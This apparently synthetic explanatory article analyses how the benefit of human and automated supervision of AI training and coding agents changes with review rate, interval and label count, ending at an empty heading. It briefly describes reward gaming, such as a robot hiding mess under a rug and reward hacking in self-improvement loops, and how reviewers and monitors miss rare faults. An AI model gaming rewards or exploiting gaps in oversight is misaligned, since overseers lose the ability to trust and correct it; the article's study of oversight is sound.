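# Diminishing Returns from More Frequent Human Supervision of AI Training and Self-Improving Agents

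## What does it mean to supervise an AI system more often?

Supervision of an AI system is any judgement, label, correction or approval that comes from outside the system and can change what it learns or does. A person who marks an email as spam supervises a filter, and so does a programmer who refuses to let a coding assistant run a command. The term is broader than "human oversight", which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as a deliberate human activity in which people monitor a system and intervene where they see a risk. Under that definition, oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Developers can supply judgements rarely, often or at every opportunity, and each one requires attention and money and causes delay. Whether more judgements make a system proportionally safer depends on what "more" and "safer" mean and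 on the kind of system.

### Four settings

The simplest setting is supervised learning. People label many examples with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its answers match those labels. An email filter learns this way from messages that users have marked as spam.

Many tasks have no single right answer to attach. A manager may be unable to write down what makes a good reply to a complaint, yet she can pick the better of two drafts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect such choices, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the main model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for the manager on all the drafts she never sees. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked this out for video games and simulated robots, where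 people compared clips one to two seconds long. If r̂ is the score for one moment of play, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(Σr̂₁) / [exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂)],

where each sum runs over the moments in one clip. Training adjusts r̂ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The stand-in is imperfect, and a model that trains too hard against it can keep raising its score while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

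*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines an agent as software that plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal, using tools and interacting with its environment. If a user asks for a cheap train to Vienna, a plain chatbot lists the options, while an agent compares fares and buys the ticket. With an agent, a supervisor can stop an action before it happens. Passing a proposed action to a person instead of letting it run is called escalation. The 17 developers interviewed for the paper, most of them at one large company, also supervised before the agent started, by restricting what it could do and planning the work with it. Such a restriction applies to every step without any review, so a low number of reviews does not by itself mean weak control.

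In a self-improvement loop, a system produces tasks, data, feedback or code changes that are used to build its next version. A maths program might generate exercises, solve them, check the answers with a calculator and train on the correct solutions. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require that such a loop run without ongoing human annotation or correction, though they allow automated verifiers and reward models. A loop that meets this requirement has no human supervision inside it, so the question is what effect adding a little would have.

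### The 2016 statement of the problem

AI safety researchers were asking how often humans should supervise AI before today's coding agents existed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named one of their research problems "scalable oversight" and explained it with an office-cleaning robot. The designers want an office that would please its user after a few hours of detailed inspection. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so they rely on signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt on the floor, and a robot can do well on these by hiding the mess under the rug. Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that a system must use human feedback efficiently "because asking too often would be annoying".

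Amodei and colleagues proposed studying this as a learning problem in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but is evaluated on all of them. The simple baseline is to ignore the unlabelled attempts and learn slowly from the rest. The aim is to use the unlabelled attempts too, and learn almost as fast as if every attempt were labelled. As a first experiment, they suggested revealing the reward on a random 10% of attempts at tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, which would test whether an agent with a tenth of the supervision learns nearly as fast. They expected this to succeed because the reward in such tasks is simple. They also considered having a person check dangerous actions, but noted that an agent may act too often or too fast for anyone to judge.

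The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) later distinguished two difficulties in scalable oversight: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate well. More frequent evaluation helps little with the second, since a reviewer who cannot follow a piece of code gains little from looking at it ten more times.

Christiano and colleagues gave an early answer to the first difficulty. Their agents learned from human judgements on less than 1% of their interactions, which took between half an hour and five hours of human time. They wrote of "diminishing returns" from asking for fewer judgements, rather than more. Five hours of labelling cost about $36 at the American minimum wage and the computing cost about $25, so further savings on labels would no longer matter much.

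### Four things "more often" can mean

Suppose a coding agent needs 60 steps to fix a bug, where a step is one command or one edit to a file. A developer stops it every 15 steps, reads three of those 15 and gives a verdict on each. After 100 such tasks, the company trains a new version of the agent on the 1,200 verdicts. Supervision can increase in four ways, each of which changes one quantity and leaves the other three the same.

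| Schedule | Review rate | Review interval | Unit judged | Feedback rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 of 60 steps (0.2) | 15 steps | one step | 1 |
| Higher review rate | 60 of 60 steps (1.0) | 15 steps | one step | 1 |
| Shorter interval | 12 of 60 steps (0.2) | 5 steps | one step | 1 |
| Smaller parts | 12 of 60 steps (0.2) | 15 steps | one line of an edit | 1 |
| More rounds | 12 of 60 steps (0.2) | 15 steps | one step | 4 |

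The review rate, which some papers call supervision frequency, is the share (from 0 to 1) of outputs, actions or training steps that a supervisor reviews. It determines the chance that a supervisor reviews a given bad step.

The review interval is the time or number of steps between reviews. It governs detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and its discovery. If the developer reads everything since the last stop and misses nothing, a fault at a random step waits an average of seven further steps under a 15-step interval and two under a 5-step interval. The interval is easily confused with the review rate, the share of steps reviewed, because a reviewer who looks only at every fifth step has an interval of five and a rate of one fifth. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) separates the two in a formal model where a person stops the agent at K of its T stages,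 incurs a penalty for each stop, and sees all the drafts accumulated since the previous stop. Even with K and T fixed, the stops can be clustered early, clustered late or spread evenly.

Judgements of smaller units tell the system more exactly what was wrong, but they are made with less context. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons of longer clips taught the reward model more per comparison but less per frame, and that single frames would have needed many more comparisons for the same result. People's responses also vary with the size of the unit. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures don't support the idea that people look more closely when they approve smaller steps, though they aren't a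 fair test of attention because most single commands are probably harmless.

A feedback round is one cycle of collecting new human judgements on the current model and training on them. The company could collect the same total of 1,200 verdicts in four batches of 300, retraining the agent after each batch. The last 300 verdicts would then be about an agent that had already been updated three times, whereas in a single round all 1,200 would be about the agent before any of these updates.

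*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied almost only the interval between inspections. A language model inspected a coding agent's recent work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and added advice. Of the 155 tasks that the agent had failed without a monitor, it solved 37 (23.87%) with inspections every 3 steps and 22 (14.19%) with inspections every 15. Of the 145 tasks that it had solved without a monitor, it solved at least 88.28% at every interval. Shorter intervals therefore seemed valuable on the first group of tasks and nearly worthless on the second. The groups were based on one unmonitored run per task, so some results would probably have changed in a second run even without a monitor. All of these figures measure task performance, not safety.

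### Four kinds of return

B(r) is the benefit of supervision at review rate r. The marginal return is the extra benefit from one more unit of supervision. For a move from r to a higher rate r′, it equals [B(r′) − B(r)] / (r′ − r). Returns are proportional if this quantity stays the same as r rises, diminishing if it is positive but falls, zero if added review doesn't change the benefit, and negative if added review reduces it. The table below uses invented figures and measures benefit as the number of serious faults that reviewers prevent per 1,000 tasks.

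| Review rate | Proportional | Diminishing | Zero above 0.25 | Negative above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 22 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 32 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 37 | 20 | 21 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 15 |

The first two columns of benefits end at the same number, so an experiment that compares only full review with no review cannot tell them apart, however large the effect it finds. Distinguishing them requires measurements at levels of review in between. When returns turn negative, full review can still be better than none. In the last column it prevents 15 faults, but half as much review would have prevented 24. Benefits could fall this way if reviewers tire and begin to approve by reflex, or if needless corrections disrupt work that was going well. Returns may diminish simply because the first reviews catch the most common faults.

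Saturation is the range in which more supervision brings little or no measurable benefit. A modest gain may still exist in this range, because a small study can fail to distinguish it from zero.

### Benefit to what?

Researchers plot at least four different outcomes on the vertical axis of such a curve. For the coding agent, task performance is the share of bugs it fixes. A safety test score measures, for example, how often the agent resists a malicious instruction in a staged test. Faults caught are the dangerous commands a reviewer stops or reports. Harm prevented is the damage that would otherwise have occurred, such as a deleted database or a leaked password.

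Supervision can affect some outcomes much more than others, even within one experiment. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attached a language model as supervisor to several self-improvement loops and compared review of every step with no review. With review, one model of 8 billion parameters scored slightly lower in coding (64.6, down from 65.5) and about the same in maths (44.9, up from 44.7). But its resistance to reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a measure of success, rose from 34.1% to 73.2%. Anyone who measured only coding and maths would have missed this improvement. The increase calls for some caution because all the resistance scores are multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test of only 41 cases, and because a smaller coding model's score stayed at 58.5%.

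One measure can saturate while another does not, as the running example shows. Suppose the project's automatic tests already catch nearly every ordinary bug. Reading more of the agent's steps then leaves the share of bugs fixed almost unchanged. But no test covers a command that wipes the customer database, and only a reviewer who sees that command before it runs can stop it, so each increase in the review rate still lowers the expected harm. The opposite case is just as possible. If a reviewer reads the logs in the evening, she will catch more faults the more she reads but prevent little of the harm, because the commands ran in the morning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that a review of outputs misses some errors, while tests before release cannot cover every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take.

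Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison between faults and harm. In a staged study, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The difference cannot come from the review rate, which was 1 in both cases because the testers and the check saw every dangerous command. To estimate harm, Anthropic had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The check thus missed about an eighth as many staged commands as the testers did, but the rate of serious harm was only 2.6 times lower. The harm comparison is weaker because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and both comparisons come from the company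 that sells the product.

### Simulated supervisors

Plotting a whole curve requires repeating the same training at many review rates, preferably several times each, and people are too slow and expensive for that. Much of the research therefore uses a simulated supervisor, which is a language model or scoring model used in place of the human. Christiano and colleagues used a program that answered instantly and always chose the clip with the higher true score. This let them average their robot experiments over five runs, compared with a single run with real people.

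The program matched human labellers more closely on some tasks than on others. On the simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on one task where they were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. On most Atari games, people did about as well as the program or slightly worse, which Christiano and colleagues attributed to possible labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of work. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) also found that people and the program produced similar results in most games, with people clearly worse in three and better in one.

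Researchers have scrutinized language models that play customers more closely than those that play supervisors. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people and found that the simulations were too cooperative and gave uniformly more positive feedback, which raised agents' success rates above those they achieved with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that success rates shifted by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator. A simulated supervisor with the same leniency would let through faults that a person might question, but neither study measures the error in a supervision experiment, because both simulated customers rather than reviewers.

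Experimenters can make a simulated supervisor less perfect. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) identifies three ways in which simulated labels differ from human ones (their form, scarcity and noise) and tests the effect of noise by adding errors. Random error at a fixed rate does not capture fatigue, which grows with the number of reviews and would therefore bend the curve most at high review rates. It also does not reproduce lasting disagreement between reviewers whose different standards pull the same system in different directions. A program that answers instantly also leaves out the delays of human review, during which an agent may wait overnight for approval or carry on without it.

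## Why would each extra review add less than the last?

### When returns do not diminish

On paper a reviewer can be free of both fatigue and delay, and with such a reviewer returns need not diminish at all. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty, and holds every output back until the reviewer has had the chance to check it. She recognises 80% of the faulty outputs she looks at. If she picks outputs at random and checks 10% of them, about 10 faulty ones come before her and she stops 8. At a review rate of 50% she stops about 40, and at 100% about 80. With N outputs, a fault rate p, a review rate r and a reviewer who recognises a share s of the faults in front of her,

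faults caught = N · p · s · r.

Each review stops 0.008 faults on average, and the ten-thousandth stops as many as the first. Because nothing goes out before the reviewer has had a chance to check it, the harm prevented also rises in proportion to the number of reviews, provided that all the faults are equally harmful.

The same arithmetic applies to factory inspection. Kinney (1990) worked it out for a carton of eggs. If an inspector checks a random sixth of the eggs and replaces the bad ones, this removes one sixth of the carton's bad eggs on average, leaving 5k/6 of the original k.

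Inspectors often add a rule that a bad sample triggers a check of the whole batch. O'Reilly's *Average Outgoing Quality* gives the textbook formula for the fault rate that remains, p · Pₐ · (N − n)/N, where N is now the size of a batch, n the size of the sample and Pₐ the probability that the batch passes. If batches of 1,000 are 5% faulty and any fault in a sample of 20 triggers a full check, about 36% of batches pass and the rule removes 65% of all faults. However, the full checks mean that inspectors review 65% of the items on average. Reviewing 65% of the items at random would remove just as many faults, because when every batch has the same fault rate, a sample contains no information about the rest of its batch.

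The result changes if half the batches are perfect and half are 10% faulty. The overall fault rate is still 5%, but the same rule removes 88% of the faults while inspectors look at only 45% of the items. So the straight line depends on people knowing nothing about the outputs they have not reviewed. When reviewing one output reveals something about others, the review can be worth far more than the single fault it might stop, but this extra value runs out as reviews accumulate.

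### Finding a fault that recurs

A coding agent that misreads one date format will misread it whenever such a date turns up. A developer who sees the mistake once can correct it for all later outputs, so what matters is the chance of seeing it at least once. If each output shows the fault with probability p, independently of the others, then n random reviews all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of finding it is

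1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault appears in 1% of outputs and each review checks one output at random, the chance of finding the fault at least once is 63% after 100 reviews, 95% after 300 and 99.3% after 500. The first 100 reviews add 63 percentage points and the last 200 add about 4. Another review helps only if all the earlier ones missed the fault, which becomes less likely with each review. If the fault appears in a fraction p of outputs, then after n reviews the next one adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the chance of finding it. For a reviewer who recognises 80% of the faults she sees, 0.8p replaces p, and her chance of finding the 1% fault within 300 reviews is 91%.

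*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023), a critique of the European Union's draft AI Act, argues that human oversight is useful only against systematic faults like these, because people cannot evaluate every output of a large system and often react too slowly to prevent the damage. That seems too strong when outputs wait for approval, since a reviewer can then also stop a one-off fault. It is about right when reviewers sample outputs after the fact.

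The formula also gives an upper limit on the fault rate when n reviews have found nothing, which is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Drug regulators use this "rule of 3" for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, sets its sample sizes the same way, requiring a few hundred runs to show that an agent causes damage less than 1% of the time. The limit is 1% after 300 clean reviews, 0.5% after 600 and 0.25% after 1,200, so each halving takes twice as many additional reviews as the one before.

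Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to safety tests, in which testers send a model prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. If a model answers harmfully 1% of the time, 299 prompts are enough to keep the risk of wrongly passing it below 5%, and AdvBench, a public set of prompts, has 520. But a model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts would answer all 520 without producing anything harmful about 59% of the time.

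### Why the curve stays straight for rare faults

The number of reviews at which returns start to fall depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose each review has a probability p of finding the fault. While the number of reviews, n, is far below 1/p, the earlier reviews have almost certainly missed the fault, so the next one adds nearly as much as the first. The chance of detection is then about np, and doubling the reviews nearly doubles it. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 outputs, returns start to fall after about a thousand times as many reviews as for a fault that occurs once in 100.

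| Reviews | Chance of finding a 1-in-100 fault | Chance of finding a 1-in-100,000 fault | Value of the next review for the rarer fault (first review = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 36.8% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 5.0% |

Suppose a system has one fault that occurs once in 100 outputs and ten different faults that each occur once in 100,000. On average, reviewers will have found 1.04 of these eleven faults after 500 reviews and 1.10 after 1,000. A chart that ended there would appear to level off, but the average rises to 7.3 after 100,000 reviews. A company that stops at 1,000 because it is no longer finding new faults has almost certainly found the common one, but has a 99% chance of having missed any given rare one.

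Returns can be nearly proportional to the number of reviews and still be very small. A thousand reviews give a 1% chance of finding the rare fault, and whether they are worth doing depends on the damage the fault would do. Kretschmer and colleagues point out that when the outcomes to avoid are rare, even a representative sample will probably contain none.

A clean record is weak evidence about rare harms. Kaur asks when a run of harmless results would at least double the odds that a model's harm rate is p/2 rather than p. With 100,000 independent trials, this happens only if p is above about 1.4 in 100,000. If p is 1 in 100,000, the same number of clean trials would multiply the odds by only about 1.6, yet a service handling a million requests a day would produce the harm ten times a day on average.

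One way round this is to get more than a yes or a no out of each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the observation that the same query can produce a harmless answer on most attempts and a harmful one occasionally. If query i has a probability pᵢ of producing the harmful behaviour, the chance of at least one failure over n queries is

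1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest pᵢ. The researchers therefore estimated pᵢ for each test query, fitted a curve to the ten highest scores and extended it to much larger numbers of queries. In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method measures safety, but it assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones. It also needs automatic scoring, and a person who reads each output once cannot estimate pᵢ.

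### Estimating how often a system fails

Sometimes a supervisor already knows that a system makes a certain kind of mistake and wants to know how often, perhaps to decide whether to release it. The typical error of an estimate from n random, independent reviews is its standard error,

√[p(1 − p)/n].

The standard error of an estimated fault rate shrinks with the square root of the number of reviews, so halving it takes four times as many. At a true fault rate of 5%, it is 2.2 percentage points after 100 reviews, 1.1 after 400 and 0.54 after 1,600. According to *How many to sample?*, a set of statistical guidelines for monitoring animal welfare, an auditor can expect to need 5,711 observations to put an upper limit of 5.5% on a true rate of 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5.25% takes 21,716.

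The square root also explains why small experiments so easily seem to find saturation. Suppose more supervision reduces a system's fault rate from 5% to 4%, a fifth fewer faults. With 1,600 reviewed outputs from each version, the difference of one percentage point has a standard error of 0.73 points, so an experimenter could not reliably distinguish it from zero. The difference reaches twice its standard error only at about 3,400 outputs from each version.

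For a rare fault, the error relative to the rate matters more than the absolute error. This relative error is roughly 1/√(np), where n is the number of reviews and p is the fault rate, or one divided by the square root of the number of faults found. A relative error of 20% therefore requires about 25 observed faults, which would take about 2.5 million reviews if the fault appears in 1 of every 100,000.

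### Reviewing the riskiest outputs first

So far the reviewer has picked outputs at random. Most organisations would rather have her check payments and file deletions before spelling corrections. Suppose a risk score sorts the 10,000 outputs, which contain 100 faults, into three groups, and she still recognises 80% of the faults she sees.

| Group, in order of review | Outputs | Faults in the group | Faults caught | Caught per 100 reviews |
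|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1,000 | 60 | 48 | 4.8 |
| Medium risk | 3,000 | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Low risk | 6,000 | 10 | 8 | 0.13 |

Returns fall steeply because she does the most useful reviews early, so the drop does not mean that review works badly. After 1,000 reviews she has caught 48 faults, whereas she would have caught 8 by selecting at random. If she reads everything, she catches 80 either way.

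The steepness of the curve depends entirely on the risk score. If the score is too low for one kind of dangerous output, those outputs will fall in the low-risk group, where review seems hardly worthwhile based on the figures. The only way to check the score itself is to review some outputs from that group at random.

Extra reviews can also go to outputs that someone has already checked. If each reviewer independently recognises 80% of faults, the first catches 80 in 100, the second catches 16 more and the third about 3 more. Later reviewers add less than this if they share the first reviewer's blind spots. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) applied several automatic checks to 456 runs in which agents handled telephone customers' problems. The benchmark's own scoring flagged 231 runs. A checker of written rules added 160, a check on whether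 actions rested on facts that still held added 10, and a monitor of unfinished runs added 6. These figures depend on the order of the checks, since a later check can add only runs that earlier ones missed, and a flag is not yet a confirmed fault. Still, the largest addition came from a different kind of check, since the scoring assessed results and the rule checker assessed the actions that led to them. Huang warns against reading the 49 unflagged runs as proof of good behaviour.

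### Learning from few labels

Catching and counting faults does not change the system. When a system learns from its reviews, what matters is how fast its decisions improve with the number of labels. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) studies a simple version of this problem, called label-efficient prediction, and gives matching upper and lower limits on the best possible performance.

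Imagine a program that must decide 10,000 times whether to block an agent's command. It has ten candidate rules and follows one of them each time. After a decision it may ask a person for the right answer, but only a limited number of times. The comparison is with the single rule that would have done best over the whole sequence, which nobody knows in advance. The program's total loss minus that rule's total loss is called the regret. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, give a method whose expected regret is at most

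n √(2 ln N / m).

Here n is the number of decisions, N is now the number of rules rather than outputs, ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and m is the average number of labels the program requests. Each decision gets an error score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a plain mistake. Dividing by n gives the excess error per decision, √(2 ln N / m).

With ten rules, the guarantee limits the excess to 21 percentage points after 100 labels, 11 after 400 and 5.4 after 1,600. Because m is under a square root, halving that limit takes four times as many labels. This matches the result for estimation because the program is in effect estimating which rule fails least often.

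The program starts by giving every rule equal weight. At each decision, it picks a rule at random in proportion to its weight, then tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with probability m/n and asks for a label only on heads. When a label arrives, the program divides each rule's mistake by m/n, to make up for the times it did not ask, and lowers the rule's weight accordingly. If it asks one time in ten, each observed mistake counts tenfold, which is right on average. The coin is essential because, if the program asked at predictable moments, the outcomes could be easy at those moments and hard at all the others.

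The excess error per decision does not depend on the number of decisions, n, so 400 labels give the same guarantee for 10,000 decisions as for a million, although the review rate falls from 4% to 0.04%. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that the excess can shrink to zero in the long run even if the number of labels grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of n. No method could do much better in general. For two rules, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi proved that any method with at most m labels has an expected regret of at least 0.14 n/√m on some sequence.

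The result assumes that every label is correct, that the set of rules is fixed and that the loss from any single decision is at most 1. The outcomes can come from any source and can even depend on the program's past choices. The guarantee limits only how much worse the program does than the best rule, so if the best of the ten rules is wrong 5% of the time, no number of labels will bring the guaranteed error rate below 5%. The limit on losses matters for safety because a wiped database and a needless refusal each count as one mistake unless someone scales the losses to reflect the difference.

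Learning is faster under easier conditions. If one rule never makes a mistake, the bound falls roughly as 1/m, so halving the excess takes only about twice as many labels. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, by Castro, Hellström and van Erven, studies a program that chooses when to ask for a label. The program needs on the order of √n labels to do as well as possible in easy cases, but in the worst case any method needs at least on the order of n.

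The timing of reviews can also change the rate. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies a program that can ask for the best action before it acts. Each answer prevents a mistake and gives the program something to learn from. Once the number of queries k is large enough, the bound falls as 1/k², so doubling the queries cuts it to a quarter. Asking before acting resembles escalation, though real reviewers seldom know the best action with certainty.

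### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas in this section assume that the reviewer's accuracy is constant, that faults occur independently and that the system doesn't change. None of these assumptions holds reliably in practice.

Reviewer accuracy matters most in the proportional case, where the number of faults caught would otherwise rise in step with the review rate. Suppose the reviewer of the 10,000 outputs recognises 80% of the faults she sees at a review rate of 10%, 60% at a rate of 50% and 40% when she must read everything. She then catches 8, 30 and 40 of the 100 faults, so returns diminish. If her accuracy at full review fell below 30%, returns would turn negative, because she would catch fewer faults than by reviewing half the outputs. Kretschmer and colleagues also doubt that people can judge whether an algorithm works as intended, and they expect a shortage of experts who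 can.

Reviews are not independent when they come in clusters. The 456 runs that Huang examined covered only 114 tasks. If no run had broken a given rule, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.66% counting by run and 2.6% counting by task. The second figure is safer because four runs of the same task are likely to succeed or fail together. Reading ten consecutive steps of one agent has the same weakness, because all ten may show a single mistake and its consequences.

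The system itself also changes. Hald (1978), in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*, observed that a factory process sooner or later goes out of control and turns out worse products until someone notices. An AI system can change even more abruptly, because its developers replace it, and during a long task an early error can grow between reviews. If a company reviewed 300 outputs a week for a year and found no faults, its 15,600 clean reviews would put the fault rate below about 0.02%, provided the system never changed. If the company retrained the system every Monday and the old results did not carry over, a week's reviews would only put the current version's fault rate below 1%. After each retraining, an extra review would again add the most information.

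## How much do more human labels improve a trained model?

The square-root limits for label-efficient prediction are worst-case guarantees, and a real model may learn faster or slower. To measure how much more labels help, developers train the same model on label sets of different sizes and test how often each version errs on examples left out of training. A plot of this error rate against the number of labels is called a learning curve.

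### Learning curves

On many tasks, the test error falls roughly as a power of the number of labels, n:

E(n) = E∞ + a · n^(−b).

E∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited labels of the same kind, a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how quickly the curve falls. Suppose E∞ is 5%, a is 2 and b is 0.5.

| Labels | Test error | Gain from doubling the labels | Gain per 100 extra labels |
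|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.0% | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 1.9 points | 0.19 points |
| 10,000 | 7.0% | 0.59 points | 0.006 points |

Each doubling of the number of labels removes 29% of the error above the 5% floor. But each doubling also takes twice as many new labels as the one before, and there is less error left to remove. Doubling the smallest set of labels lowers the error a thousand times as much per added label as doubling the largest.

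Halving the error above the floor, E∞, takes twice as many labels if b is 1, four times as many if b is 0.5 and sixteen times as many if b is 0.25. Developers have to estimate a, b and E∞ from a few training runs, and a curve fitted to small sets of labels can give a badly wrong estimate of the floor.

Test error is also an average over all the test examples. If requests for help with poisons make up 0.5% of them, mishandling every such request adds only half a percentage point to a model's error. That is less than the gain from the last doubling in the table, so the error curve can look good even when the model fails completely on the cases that matter most for safety.

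### A new item, or another label for an old one?

Some of the remaining error comes from people mislabelling the data. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) studied how a developer should deal with these mistakes. They took 12 data sets with known answers, flipped labels at random to simulate careless labellers, and trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, on the resulting data. They measured classification accuracy, not safety.

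A developer with money for more labels can spend it on new items, or can ask more people about old items and take the majority view. If 2N + 1 people label an item with one of two answers, and each is independently right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

q = Σ (2N+1 choose i) · p^(2N+1−i) · (1 − p)^i, summed over i = 0 to N,

where i is the number of wrong votes. With labellers who are right 80% of the time, one alone gives 0.8. Three give 0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.896, and five give 0.8⁵ + 5 · 0.8⁴ · 0.2 + 10 · 0.8³ · 0.2² = 0.942. The first two extra labellers add 9.6 percentage points and the next two add 4.6.

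Extra labels help less when labellers make the same mistakes. Suppose one item in ten misleads everybody, perhaps because it makes a confident but false medical claim. If each labeller is still right 80% of the time overall, they must be right on eight ninths of the other items.

| Labellers | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, 10% of items mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
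| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |

In the last column, the values never exceed 90%, regardless of the number of labellers. If people shared all their errors, five votes would be no more accurate than one. Sheng and colleagues expected real labellers to make correlated errors, but the labellers they simulated made uncorrelated errors.

Voting also helps less when labellers differ in skill. If three independent labellers are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 90.2% of the time, barely more often than the best labeller. If their rates are 65%, 80% and 95%, the majority is right only 91% of the time, and the developer would do better to use the best labeller's answers alone.

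Relabelling old examples can improve a model more than labelling new ones, depending on how noisy the labels are and how many examples the developer already has. On a mushroom data set, Sheng and colleagues found that relabelling helped more when labels were right 60% of the time and the model already had 100 examples, but that labelling new examples helped more when labels were right 80% of the time and the model had only 50. The second result makes sense because a model can learn little about unseen mushrooms from 50 examples, even if every label is correct.

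Buying several labels per item can be worthwhile when new items are expensive. When finding a new item cost three times as much as labelling it, and labels were right 60% of the time, buying five labels per item gave better accuracy for the same money on 11 of the 12 data sets and tied on the other. This reason mostly doesn't apply to preference labels, since a language model can write two more drafts for almost nothing. A developer would collect more labels on the same drafts mainly because the first labels are unreliable.

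The benefit of extra labels also depends on which items get them. Relabeling the items on which people disagreed most worked poorly. It used up most of the labels on a few items and never returned to an item that had received several identical wrong labels. A better rule combined the uncertainty left by the existing labels with the uncertainty of a model trained on them. When labels were 60% accurate, classifiers trained using this rule averaged 79.5% accuracy over the 12 data sets, compared with 73.7% when each item got its extra labels in turn.

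### More preferences or more prompts?

Developers can add data to RLHF by collecting more human judgements to train the reward model, or by giving the main model more prompts to train on while the reward model scores its answers. Only the judgements require people, so a study that adds prompts does not measure the return on human labels, even if it reports that "RLHF data" has stopped helping.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) varied both the data used to train the reward model and the prompts used to train the language model. They worked mainly with GLM4-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and compared it with models of about 32 billion and 200 billion. When they trained on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward rose steadily, but scores on maths and coding tests improved quickly at first and then levelled off. This plateau is weak evidence about the value of human labels,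 because the judgements behind the reward model stayed the same throughout. Hou and colleagues suspected that errors in the reward model caused the plateau, and more or better labels might reduce those errors.

A fixed reward model also helped larger models less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter model to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one.

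The researchers varied the reward model's own training data, using up to 11,000 maths questions with 5 to 40 sampled solutions to each. They then used the reward model to choose the best of 4 or of 64 new solutions to each test question. More data helped, and adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same questions. For example, 55,000 solutions produced a better reward model when they came from 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each than from 1,375 questions with 40 each.

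Hou and colleagues described the gain from adding questions as "nearly linear". On an ordinary scale, that would mean returns had not yet begun to diminish, but equal gains from successive doublings also make a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and they only went from an eighth of the questions to all of them. The experiment measured task performance, and its labels recorded whether a solution was correct, which is much less ambiguous than whether a person prefers it. It therefore supports collecting varied questions in maths but does not show how many human preferences a reward model needs.

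More prompts can even make a model worse. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that overall performance fell noticeably as the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% and then 50%. The researchers concluded that good prompts are scarce. This experiment also did not vary the number of human preferences.

### Asking people only about the doubtful cases

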